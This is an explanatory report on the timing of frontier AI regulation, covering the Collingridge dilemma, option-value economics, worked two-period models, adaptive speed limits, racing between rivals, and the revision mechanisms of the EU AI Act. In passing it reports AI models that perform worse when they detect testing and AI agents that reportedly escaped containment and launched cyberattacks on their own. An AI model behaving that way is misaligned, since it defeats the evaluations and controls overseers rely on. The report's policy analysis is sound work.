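# Tightening AI Regulation as Capabilities Advance: How Rules Can Be Revisited, What Would Trigger It, and the Case Against Waiting

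## What it means to revisit AI rules, and who disagrees

AI regulation is the set of laws, official guidance and voluntary commitments that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decision software. But many governments have kept the rules for the most capable systems light, and say they can tighten them if the technology becomes more dangerous.

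Tightening AI rules can mean new duties for companies, a law that covers more of them, stronger powers for a regulator, or an outright ban. Governments regularly tighten rules for food, cars and banks. With AI, the dispute is mostly about whether stricter rules would come in time to prevent most of the harm.

### Frontier models

The dispute centres on frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines these as the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then support many different applications. Which models count as frontier therefore changes as more capable ones appear. In March 2025 the term covered Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3; by July 2026 OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6.

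Some writers define the frontier by danger instead. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the phrase "frontier AI regulation" to a 2023 proposal about models whose capabilities might threaten public safety. Under that definition, a highly capable but harmless model is not a frontier model. Defining frontier models as the most capable of their time suits a discussion of timing better, because a new danger would probably appear first in those models.

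Frontier models learn their abilities through training. Developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network, which has billions of adjustable connections, and an algorithm changes the strength of those connections when the network makes errors. Even when the goal is only to predict the next word, the network picks up skills such as programming or chemistry as it improves, sometimes suddenly. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of OpenAI's o1, which improved sharply in mathematics, a subject in which critics had dismissed earlier models.

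Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. They cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge in training, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientific assessment that governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Inspecting the finished network helps little, since researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Developers therefore rely on tests, which can miss problems. In one experiment they describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Some models can also tell a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse when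 tested than in other settings. A model can also gain abilities after its initial training, when developers refine it or let it use more computing power on each answer.

This affects how models are released. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities, according to *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about their usefulness for cyberattacks. Officials made both requests after the models had been built.

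### The EU, California and the UK

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few and sets heavy duties for others, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose models, with the strictest duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

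California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns.

The UK has no general AI statute. It leaves AI to the regulators and laws that already deal with data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety.

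None of the three requires a company to get official approval before it releases a frontier model, as a drug maker must before it sells a new medicine. Rules could be much stricter than any of them.

### The timing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave the classic account of why such rules tend to come at the wrong time. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his 1980 statement of it. While a technology is young, a society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge called what happens in between entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too, and firms and experts gain a stake in keeping it as it is.

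Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He preferred to make decisions that people can correct, by keeping several technical options open, favouring those with low fixed costs, and avoiding commitments that nobody can make in small steps. He warned about long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has at least two of these features. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies have announced hundreds of billions in spending on data centres. But developers replace their models often, so a regulator who misses one generation may get a chance to regulate the next. That chance disappears with open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and nobody can recall them once they are published.

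*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats the dilemma as a real tension, but not one that always prevents later control. Industrial countries cleaned up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Even civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the worst case, has a far better safety record than its early critics expected. But the article says that letting rules lag and then catch up works only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible harm in the meantime. It works best where people already understand how the harm comes about, as with exhaust fumes. The article's hard cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined, which is a fair description of a general-purpose AI model. The history of pollution control therefore offers only limited support to a government that wants to wait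 on AI.

Bengio and colleagues describe a version of the problem specific to AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful measures and then be stuck with them, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried that technologies become hard to change. In the evidence dilemma, bad rules can become hard to change too, which gives legislators who are cautious about acting early a better argument than Collingridge did.

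The speeds are also further apart than in his examples. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who help summarise the evidence on AI in an annual report, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had begun to publish updates between editions because one report a year could not capture the pace. The 2026 edition, which came out in February and drew on research published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for "loss of control", in which AI operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In September the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the UN Security Council that AI agents had broken out of their containment and launched coordinated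 cyberattacks on their own. The two statements don't contradict each other, because an agent that escapes a test is still some way from a system nobody can stop. But the evidence moved that far in seven months, and few legislatures could have passed a law in that time.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it.

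### The two positions

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentioned two arrangements that might ease the dilemma. In one, new evidence of a risk triggers specific countermeasures. In the other, developers must produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The two main positions on AI regulation differ in roughly the same way.

The first position holds that governments should start with light, flexible rules and tighten them when the evidence warrants it. Conservative and Labour governments in Britain have both held it. Rishi Sunak, as prime minister in 2023, said "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", and asked how a government could write sensible laws for a technology that people did not yet fully understand. In February 2024 his government said it expected every country to eventually want binding requirements for highly capable models,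 but that existing arrangements would do for now. The Labour government that followed had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. In September 2026 it was still relying on existing law, though a spokesperson said "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

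There is a serious case for waiting. A rule that lawmakers write without knowing enough may miss the real danger, drive investment abroad or deprive people of useful products, and it may quickly go out of date. For example, the drafters of the EU's compute threshold used the amount of computing power that goes into training a model as a rough measure of its capability, but developers have since found ways to get better results by using more computing power after training, when the model is answering questions. Waiting also keeps choices open until more is known, a benefit economists call option value.

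The second position holds that AI is unlike earlier technologies and needs its own rules before the evidence is complete. Its best-known advocate, Bengio, called the threat "unprecedented" in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* and said that developers should have to satisfy independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy. This would shift the burden of proof from governments, which under the first position need evidence of danger before they restrict a company, to companies, which would need evidence of safety before they go ahead. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members come from three parties, put the case more mildly in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It wrote that frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it serves many purposes, and that the most capable models are advancing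 faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

The second position combines two separate claims. The first is that AI is new in kind, and critics cite its generality, its speed and the chance that it will come to act against its makers' wishes. The second is that governments should act before they have full evidence. Bengio himself takes his models for licensing AI from medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, all old technologies. Someone could accept the second claim because of those precedents and still think the first is overblown.

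Many people hold a position in between. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They point out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s also called for more evidence, which served to delay regulation. They argue that the first rules should be designed to produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues lean the same way for California, favoring disclosure by companies, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Such rules are light enough for many who hold the first position. They also address a problem with waiting, since companies hold much of the evidence a government would be waiting for.

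### What the first position needs

"Regulate lightly now, tighten later" is a plan with several parts, and it needs all four of these:

1. A reason to wait. The delay has to teach the government something useful, and the harm that happens meanwhile has to be small or reversible.
2. A legal means of change. Somebody must have the authority to make the rules stricter, preferably faster than an ordinary law can pass.
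3. A trigger, that is, a condition fixed in advance that starts a review or brings stricter rules into force once it is met. Without one, "when the evidence warrants it" means whatever the government of the day wants it to mean.
4. Action once the trigger is met. By then companies, customers and perhaps the state itself will depend on the technology, so this is where Collingridge's entrenchment does its damage.

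Strength in one part cannot make up for the lack of another. Even an excellent trigger produces only a warning if there is no legal power to act on it. Britain was still putting that legal power in place in the autumn of 2026. In October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world they are, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said British law still lacked, among other things, a statutory right of access to models, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop.

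## When it pays to wait before regulating

The plan to regulate AI lightly now and tighten the rules later is justified only if there is a reason to wait. About fifty years ago, economists worked out when waiting is worthwhile in decisions about forests and other natural areas.

### Option value and irreversibility

Suppose the owner of a forest could clear it for farmland. She knows roughly what the farm would earn, but not what the forest is worth, because it may hold plants of great medical value or nothing special. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare the farm's value with the forest's expected value and pick the larger. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this comparison leans too far towards clearing. The owner can't restore the forest once she has cleared it, but if she waits, she can still clear it next year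 and can use whatever she learns in the meantime to decide.

Arrow and Fisher called the gain from waiting quasi-option value. It is closely related to the option value that investors see in postponing a purchase. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owner can keep or clear. If she waits and the forest turns out to be valuable, she can keep it and get 320 instead of the 140 from clearing it. If it turns out to be worth little, she can clear it and get 140 instead of the 60 from keeping it. An owner who had promised at the start to preserve the forest forever would get 320 or 60, and one who had cleared it at once could never get the 320.

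Henry (1974) developed the same idea in the same year in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Henry is also known for the "irreversibility effect", the principle that someone who expects better information before the next decision should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this experimentally in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, and participants' choices strongly supported it.

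An irreversible action can still be worth taking. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the original article's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". Waiting also has no option value if no new information will emerge.

In the forest example, development is the irreversible step, so the owner should be slower to develop. Supporters of light AI regulation use the same argument to postpone rules, because strict rules are also hard to undo. But releasing an open-weight model is hard to undo too. The OECD chapter describes the same conflict in climate policy, where both the spending on emissions cuts and the warming are irreversible. Both sides can therefore argue for keeping options open, and somebody has to compare the two irreversible losses. The precautionary principle doesn't remove the need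 for this comparison. In the version that Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote, uncertainty should not delay measures against large and irreversible damage "at an acceptable cost", but the principle doesn't specify what cost is acceptable.

A government that plans to tighten its rules later may not really hold an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier work on investment that the holder of an option needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime, and a meaningful choice when the time comes. An investor who buys a stock option can lose only what it cost, but a government that waits on AI could face harm far larger than anything it gained by waiting.

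### A two-period example

A small example shows how much harm a government can accept in exchange for the benefit of light rules. Suppose light rules bring a benefit of B = 10 in each period compared with strict rules, in billions of dollars or any other unit. There is a 5 percent chance (p = 0.05) that AI is dangerous, in which case it would do harm worth H = 1,000 if nobody tightened the rules. Strict rules prevent all of the harm but lose all of the benefit. At the end of period one, the government learns whether AI is dangerous and adjusts the rules accordingly.

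The remaining number is q, the share of the harm that happens, or that nobody can prevent any more, before stricter rules take effect.

A government that starts light and tightens if it has to can expect:

- 10 in period one;
- another 10 in period two if AI is safe, which has a 95 percent chance, so 9.5;
- a loss of q × 1,000 if AI is dangerous, which has a 5 percent chance, so 50q.

That adds up to 19.5 − 50q.

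A government that starts strict and loosens if it can gets nothing in period one. In period two it gets 10 if AI is safe, so it can expect 9.5.

Starting light is better when 19.5 − 50q is greater than 9.5, which means q must be below 0.20. The 9.5 on both sides cancels out, so in general starting light is better if B is greater than p × q × H. With these numbers, waiting is better if the government would still prevent more than four fifths of the harm.

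This assumes that people learn the truth whatever the rules are. Suppose instead that they can learn it only by deploying AI. A government that starts strict then reaches period two knowing no more than before. If it loosened the rules then, it would gain 10 and risk an expected loss of 50, with no later period to correct the mistake. So it stays strict and gets nothing in either period. Starting light still brings 19.5 − 50q, which is now better whenever q is below 0.39. The limit almost doubles because starting strict now also forgoes the expected 9.5 in period two.

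Both limits move a lot when the assumptions change.

| Chance that AI is dangerous (p) | Harm if it is (H) | Limit on q if the truth comes out anyway | Limit on q if only deployment reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.00 | No limit |

In the last row, a government can start with light rules even if it would act too late to prevent any harm. In the third row, it can do so only if it would still prevent at least 96 percent of the harm. People who disagree about waiting may have different rows in mind.

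The third row better fits the worst harms. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per head. So if AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, p × H would be more than a year's GDP. Even if light rules added 5 percent of GDP, a generous guess, q would have to be below 0.05 for waiting to be worthwhile. For a harm like biased hiring software, H is far smaller and waiting may well be worthwhile, so a government can reasonably wait on some dangers and not others.

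q depends on how fast the harm builds up compared with how fast the government responds. If a harm builds up evenly over ten years and stricter rules take two years to arrive, q is 0.20, which is exactly the first limit. If the same harm builds up over six months, the same delay makes q equal to 1. With an open-weight model, q could jump on the day of release, before anyone has been hurt.

### Learning with time

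Economists have built fuller models of the same choice. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023, final version 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back, in which case it suffers damage in proportion to how productive the new technology has become. People learn about the risk simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

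A sector should switch once its immediate gain is greater than

μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck).

Here μ is the currently believed probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. As μ falls, more sectors pass the test. Sectors with the smallest potential losses adopt first, and under reasonable conditions adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

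Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, a 50 percent chance of getting stuck, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology raises growth from 2 percent a year to 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years, because a year without a disaster is weak evidence of safety when a disaster would be slow to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

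If the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology should be adopted more slowly for two reasons. A disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful, and a few years' delay matters little when the future is expected to be so much richer. This result depends on damages being large and rising in proportion to productivity. Even then, it need not hold at the start, when faster growth also helps the new technology pull ahead of the old one. If rules or other measures could prevent misuse, faster adoption could be best.

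*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse risks from frontier AI, points out that the approach also needs an advance estimate of the damages, which a regulator might greatly overestimate. The decades in the example are best read as illustrating how strong the motive for caution can be, and they are a poor guide to how long anyone should wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman also show that unregulated companies adopt new technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. As one remedy, they consider a "regulatory sandbox" that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves other sectors free to adopt it. They prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation. In the dangerous sectors, such a policy starts strict and loosens later, which is the opposite of what many governments plan for AI.

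But a sandbox of this kind only controls who uses the technology. That works for concerns about AI in schools or banks, though less well for frontier models, because a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it, before any sector has adopted it.

### Learning through use

In that model, people learn about the technology's harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines what happens if people can discover the harm only by using AI. Gans's model has two periods, and adoption can range from none to full. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of adoption, so full adoption always reveals the harm and 10 percent adoption reveals it one time in ten.

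Suppose the government can reverse adoption. Then full adoption in period one is better than none when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0,

where b is the benefit, μ the chance that AI is harmful, d the damage in one period and δ the weight given to the second period. With the numbers from the example, and qH as the damage, this becomes 10 − 50q + 9.5 > 0. That is the case with the limit of 0.39. Under lab learning the condition is only b > μd, which gives back the limit of 0.20. So a government that can learn only through use has a reason to let AI spread faster than it otherwise would.

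The reason to wait before regulating weakens if adoption is irreversible. A government optimistic enough to adopt AI even with no chance of learning more should adopt it more slowly, because it may be unable to undo adoption if it discovers harms. A pessimistic government should still allow some adoption to learn from it, unless it is so pessimistic that no likely finding would change its mind.

Much therefore depends on which harms only deployment can reveal. Gans thinks testing before release works for things that behave the same way in the laboratory and outside it, such as drugs, but less well when the effect depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. Fisher and Hanemann had looked at the same question for natural resources. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil,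 but biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann thought cases like the forest were often the relevant ones.

AI poses both kinds of harm. Developers can test whether a model helps with biological weapons before they release it, though the tests sometimes miss things, but they can't test in advance how it will affect employment. The harms that only deployment reveals are mostly the slower ones, for which q is likely to be low anyway, so Gans's argument is strongest where governments already had good reason to wait. The argument also fits the harms Gans had in mind, chiefly lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Gans associated catastrophic harm more with a future artificial general intelligence than with the AI of early 2024.

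Even when deployment is the only way to learn, a government may not need much of it. Suppose that releasing AI to 5 percent of its users is enough to reveal the truth, and that benefits and harms shrink in proportion. This trial brings 0.5 in period one and an expected 9.5 in period two, and risks 2.5q, for a total of 10 − 2.5q. Full release brings 19.5 − 50q, which is now better only if q is below 0.20, so the trial removes the whole advantage that light rules had gained from learning through use. The limited release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" was roughly a trial of this kind, although a few chosen partners may use a model very differently from the general public.

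Deployment may also fail to reveal the danger. If it reveals the danger only nine times in ten, and an unnoticed danger does its full damage, the limit falls from 0.39 to about 0.32.

### Speed limits

The analysis so far has assumed that the government and the companies know the same things. In practice a company knows much more about its own models, and it gains more from success than it loses from a disaster, because others bear most of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what rule a regulator should choose if it doesn't know what the company knows, how it learns, or exactly what it wants. They allow for learning both through use and with time. They also assume that the technology is irreversible, meaning that a company can scale it up or hold it steady but can't scale it back.

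One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as it learns more. Companies face no tax or penalty below the cap.

Their first theorem is that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. To see roughly why, suppose the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. Then no rule can serve the public better than letting the regulator set the pace, which is what the speed limit does. If the company does know more, it can only use that knowledge to go slower, because it can't exceed the limit. It would go slower if it had seen a bad sign, or if it wanted to stay small in case one appeared. The company's private knowledge can only help the public, because the company cares less about the harm than the public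 does, and so any worry big enough to slow the company down is big enough for the public to welcome the delay.

An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), found that taxes can't offer this protection. The danger is a company that becomes a little more optimistic with every month in which nothing goes wrong, and is always just confident enough to carry on when the public, knowing the same facts, would want it to stop. If a tax is the only restraint, there is no limit to how badly this can turn out for the public. A hard cap stops the company. The cap should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change, so a regulator that can't examine the models has no basis for moving it. This is a good argument for inspection powers like those Britain proposed in October.

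A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point at which it would do better to switch to a different rule. Promises to be strict later are often not time-consistent, because the regulator may no longer want to carry them out once a company has scaled up the technology. In the second theorem of the 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the worst-case guarantee.

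This is a problem for a government that promises to regulate lightly now and strictly later, because it may find reasons not to tighten the rules when the time comes. But the theorems don't show that the rules should be strict today. They concern the form of the rule and leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. A cap could start too high to affect any company. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not done significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. They add that governments might not act even if action were warranted.

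### Rivals, lobbying and slow laws

All three models have a single government that is free to wait, but a government with foreign rivals has less freedom. Standard theory predicts that people will delay an irreversible investment when they are very uncertain about it, but Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up their spending on AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which whoever waits may lose the prize.

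A rival country changes the calculation in the two-period example. Suppose half of the expected harm would come from abroad regardless of domestic rules. Strict rules would then prevent only half as much harm, and the limit on q would rise from 0.20 to 0.40. If every country reasons this way and starts with light rules, together they cause the harm that each thought it couldn't prevent. The same reasoning will still apply in period two, when the government is supposed to tighten its rules.

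Modeling suggests that a common rule could slow the AI race considerably. In an illustrative scenario from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they take 69 months. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, companies will race even when they expect a net loss from winning.

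Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are somewhat more hopeful. They study two companies that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. The companies race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and they hold each other back; in between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to keep up when a company can hide its progress, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

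A rival also limits how long a government can wait, and waiting helps only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't catch up. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the deadline is 30 months away. The most advanced model's risk starts at about 57 times the ceiling. If safety research gets all of the company's computing power and is as productive as assumed in the scenario, it needs about 17 months to close that gap. If it is little more than half as productive, it needs all 30 months, which leaves no time for development. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the regulator would have to make both promises without knowing whether it could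 keep them.

All three models also leave out lobbying. In the two-period example, the government always tightens once it learns of the danger. In reality, companies that have grown rich under light rules will argue against tightening, and may win. Even if tightening were instantaneous, so that q was zero, a one-in-five chance that it never happened would bring an expected loss of 10 and cancel the whole benefit of starting light. Lobbying can also keep strict rules in place. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics' fear that intervention would mainly protect established companies, which would then have reason to defend the rules. If a government that starts strict would loosen only half the time after learning that AI is safe, the limit on q rises from 0.20 to just under 0.30. The case for starting light is therefore stronger in countries that rarely repeal regulations and weaker in those where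 industry usually gets its way.

Finally, the rules in these models change as soon as the government's beliefs do. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that legal rules take time to put into effect, but they treat the delay as an extension of their model and another reason for a speed limit. A real government has to notice the danger, agree on a response, pass it and enforce it, and each step adds to q. If a harm unfolded evenly over three years, a limit of 0.20 would leave the government about seven months to complete these steps, and a limit of 0.39 would leave about fourteen. Some critics think a government could lose the ability to regulate altogether, in which case q would be 1.

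## How laws are written so that they can be changed

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. It would have come too late to prevent any harm that built up over those three years. Legislators can't do much about how long a first law takes, but they can write it so that the next change comes faster. Some provisions only require a review of the rules. Others let officials change the rules without a new law, and a few bring stricter rules into force automatically.

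### Review clauses and sunset clauses

A review clause requires somebody, usually a ministry or a regulator, to reassess a law by a set date. Legislatures pass these clauses easily because they change nothing by themselves. If the reviewer's report recommends stricter rules, the legislature still has to pass them in the ordinary way. A review clause can therefore help lawmakers notice a problem sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time they need to fix it.

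Under many review clauses, even noticing a problem can take years. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, compared eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024, including the AI Act. Reviews typically come every three to five years, and six of the eight laws use phrases such as "where appropriate", which leave open whether a review leads to any action. Under all eight, only the Commission can start a revision.

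A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, whereas a rule with a review clause stays in force if legislators do nothing. Whether a sunset clause helps people who want strict rules depends on what expires. If a safety duty has a sunset clause, its opponents can end it by blocking renewal, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Its long-term renewal had stalled by June 2026, partly because some politicians objected to the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

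### Delegated acts and agency rulemaking

A legislature can also let another body change the rules. In the EU, a law can allow the Commission to amend the law's "non-essential" parts, such as technical annexes, through a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can veto a delegated act but can't rewrite it.

The closest American equivalent is agency rulemaking. Congress or a state legislature tells an agency to write binding rules on a subject. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final rule with its reasons. Companies can then sue, and a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute or that the agency justified badly. In 2024, federal courts stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that wants to regulate a new danger from AI therefore needs a clear grant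 of power, which is hard for Congress to write before anyone knows what the danger is.

These powers save the months or years a legislature would need, but they work only if the officials who hold them want to use them.

### Codes of practice

A code of practice spells out what a vaguer law requires. Regulators and companies usually draft it together and can revise it without going back to the legislature, so it can change faster than almost any other kind of rule. But companies don't have to sign, and in 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's first code for general-purpose models. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

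The EU slightly weakened its codes in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" anyway, and that developers can still rely on a code that regulators have assessed as adequate. A regulator could negotiate a stricter code quickly, but the companies that most needed it might refuse it.

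### Rules that tighten by themselves

Contingent laws contain stricter terms that start once some condition is met. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, argues that legislators should pass such laws now, before they know how AI will develop. The proposal uses three tools:

- A trigger brings a rule into force all at once. For example, developers might have to stop training models on research about people's psychological weaknesses once models reach a certain benchmark.
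- A sliding scale tightens a rule by degrees, such as by restricting who may use medical research models as those models become more powerful.
- A decision tree contains different laws for different futures. If AI destroys jobs, unemployment benefits rise, and if it creates them, the government cuts corporate subsidies.

Few of the rules in a contingent law would apply on the day it passed, so a legislator who doubts that AI is dangerous would have less reason to oppose it. Companies would also know in advance what would happen to them. Skladany prefers contingent laws to the if-then commitments that several AI companies have made voluntarily, because those don't cover every company, carry no penalties, and let each company decide what counts as safe enough.

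But someone still has to establish that the condition has been met. A company may dispute the measurement or train its models to score just below the threshold. The legislature can also repeal a strict rule shortly before it takes effect, when the companies it affects have the most reason to lobby. Skladany considers legislators' constant ability to amend these laws an advantage, but it also makes a promise of stricter rules later less believable.

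The EU considered a contingent rule and decided against it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk AI in fields such as hiring should start six months after it confirmed that technical standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final law drops the condition and sets 2 December 2027 as the start date. The deadline in the Commission's proposal is worth copying, because the strict rules would have started even if the Commission had never confirmed anything. A law that tightened only when an official declared a danger would need the same kind of protection against an official who kept delaying the declaration.

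### What the EU can change, and what it has changed

The AI Act combines most of these devices. Its main revision powers, as they stand after the July 2026 amendments, are as follows.

| Provision | What can change | Who decides | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 112(1) | Nothing directly; yearly assessment of the high-risk and prohibited lists | Commission reports to Parliament and Council | First report in May 2026 |
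| Article 7 | High-risk uses within eight fixed areas | Commission, by delegated act | Not used by May 2026 |
| Article 51(3) | The computing threshold for models with systemic risk | Commission, by delegated act | No commitment to change it by April 2026 |
| Article 5 | Prohibited practices | Parliament and Council, by a new law | Two bans added in July 2026 |
| Article 2(13) | Duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | Commission, by delegated act | New; first acts due by August 2027 |
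| Rest of Article 112 | Nothing directly; wider reviews | Commission reports and may propose a law | First reports due in 2028 |

*Article 112* requires wider, less frequent reviews. The European Commission has until August 2028 to examine whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for general-purpose models, has enough power. It must review the whole Act by August 2029 and the Act's enforcement by August 2031. A four-year cycle is unlikely to catch a fast-moving danger, so the yearly assessment and the delegated acts would have to do that.

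To add a use of AI to the high-risk list, the Commission must show that the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the first test of this procedure. The Commission consulted the member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation, and reviewed a database of 3,791 AI incidents compiled by the OECD mainly from news coverage. Most member states that took part saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, and many said the same of the high-risk list. About 20 percent of consultation respondents wanted additions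 to the high-risk list, and slightly more than 10 percent wanted new bans. The Commission decided to keep monitoring many of the uses that worried people, such as AI companions, therapy chatbots and debt collection software.

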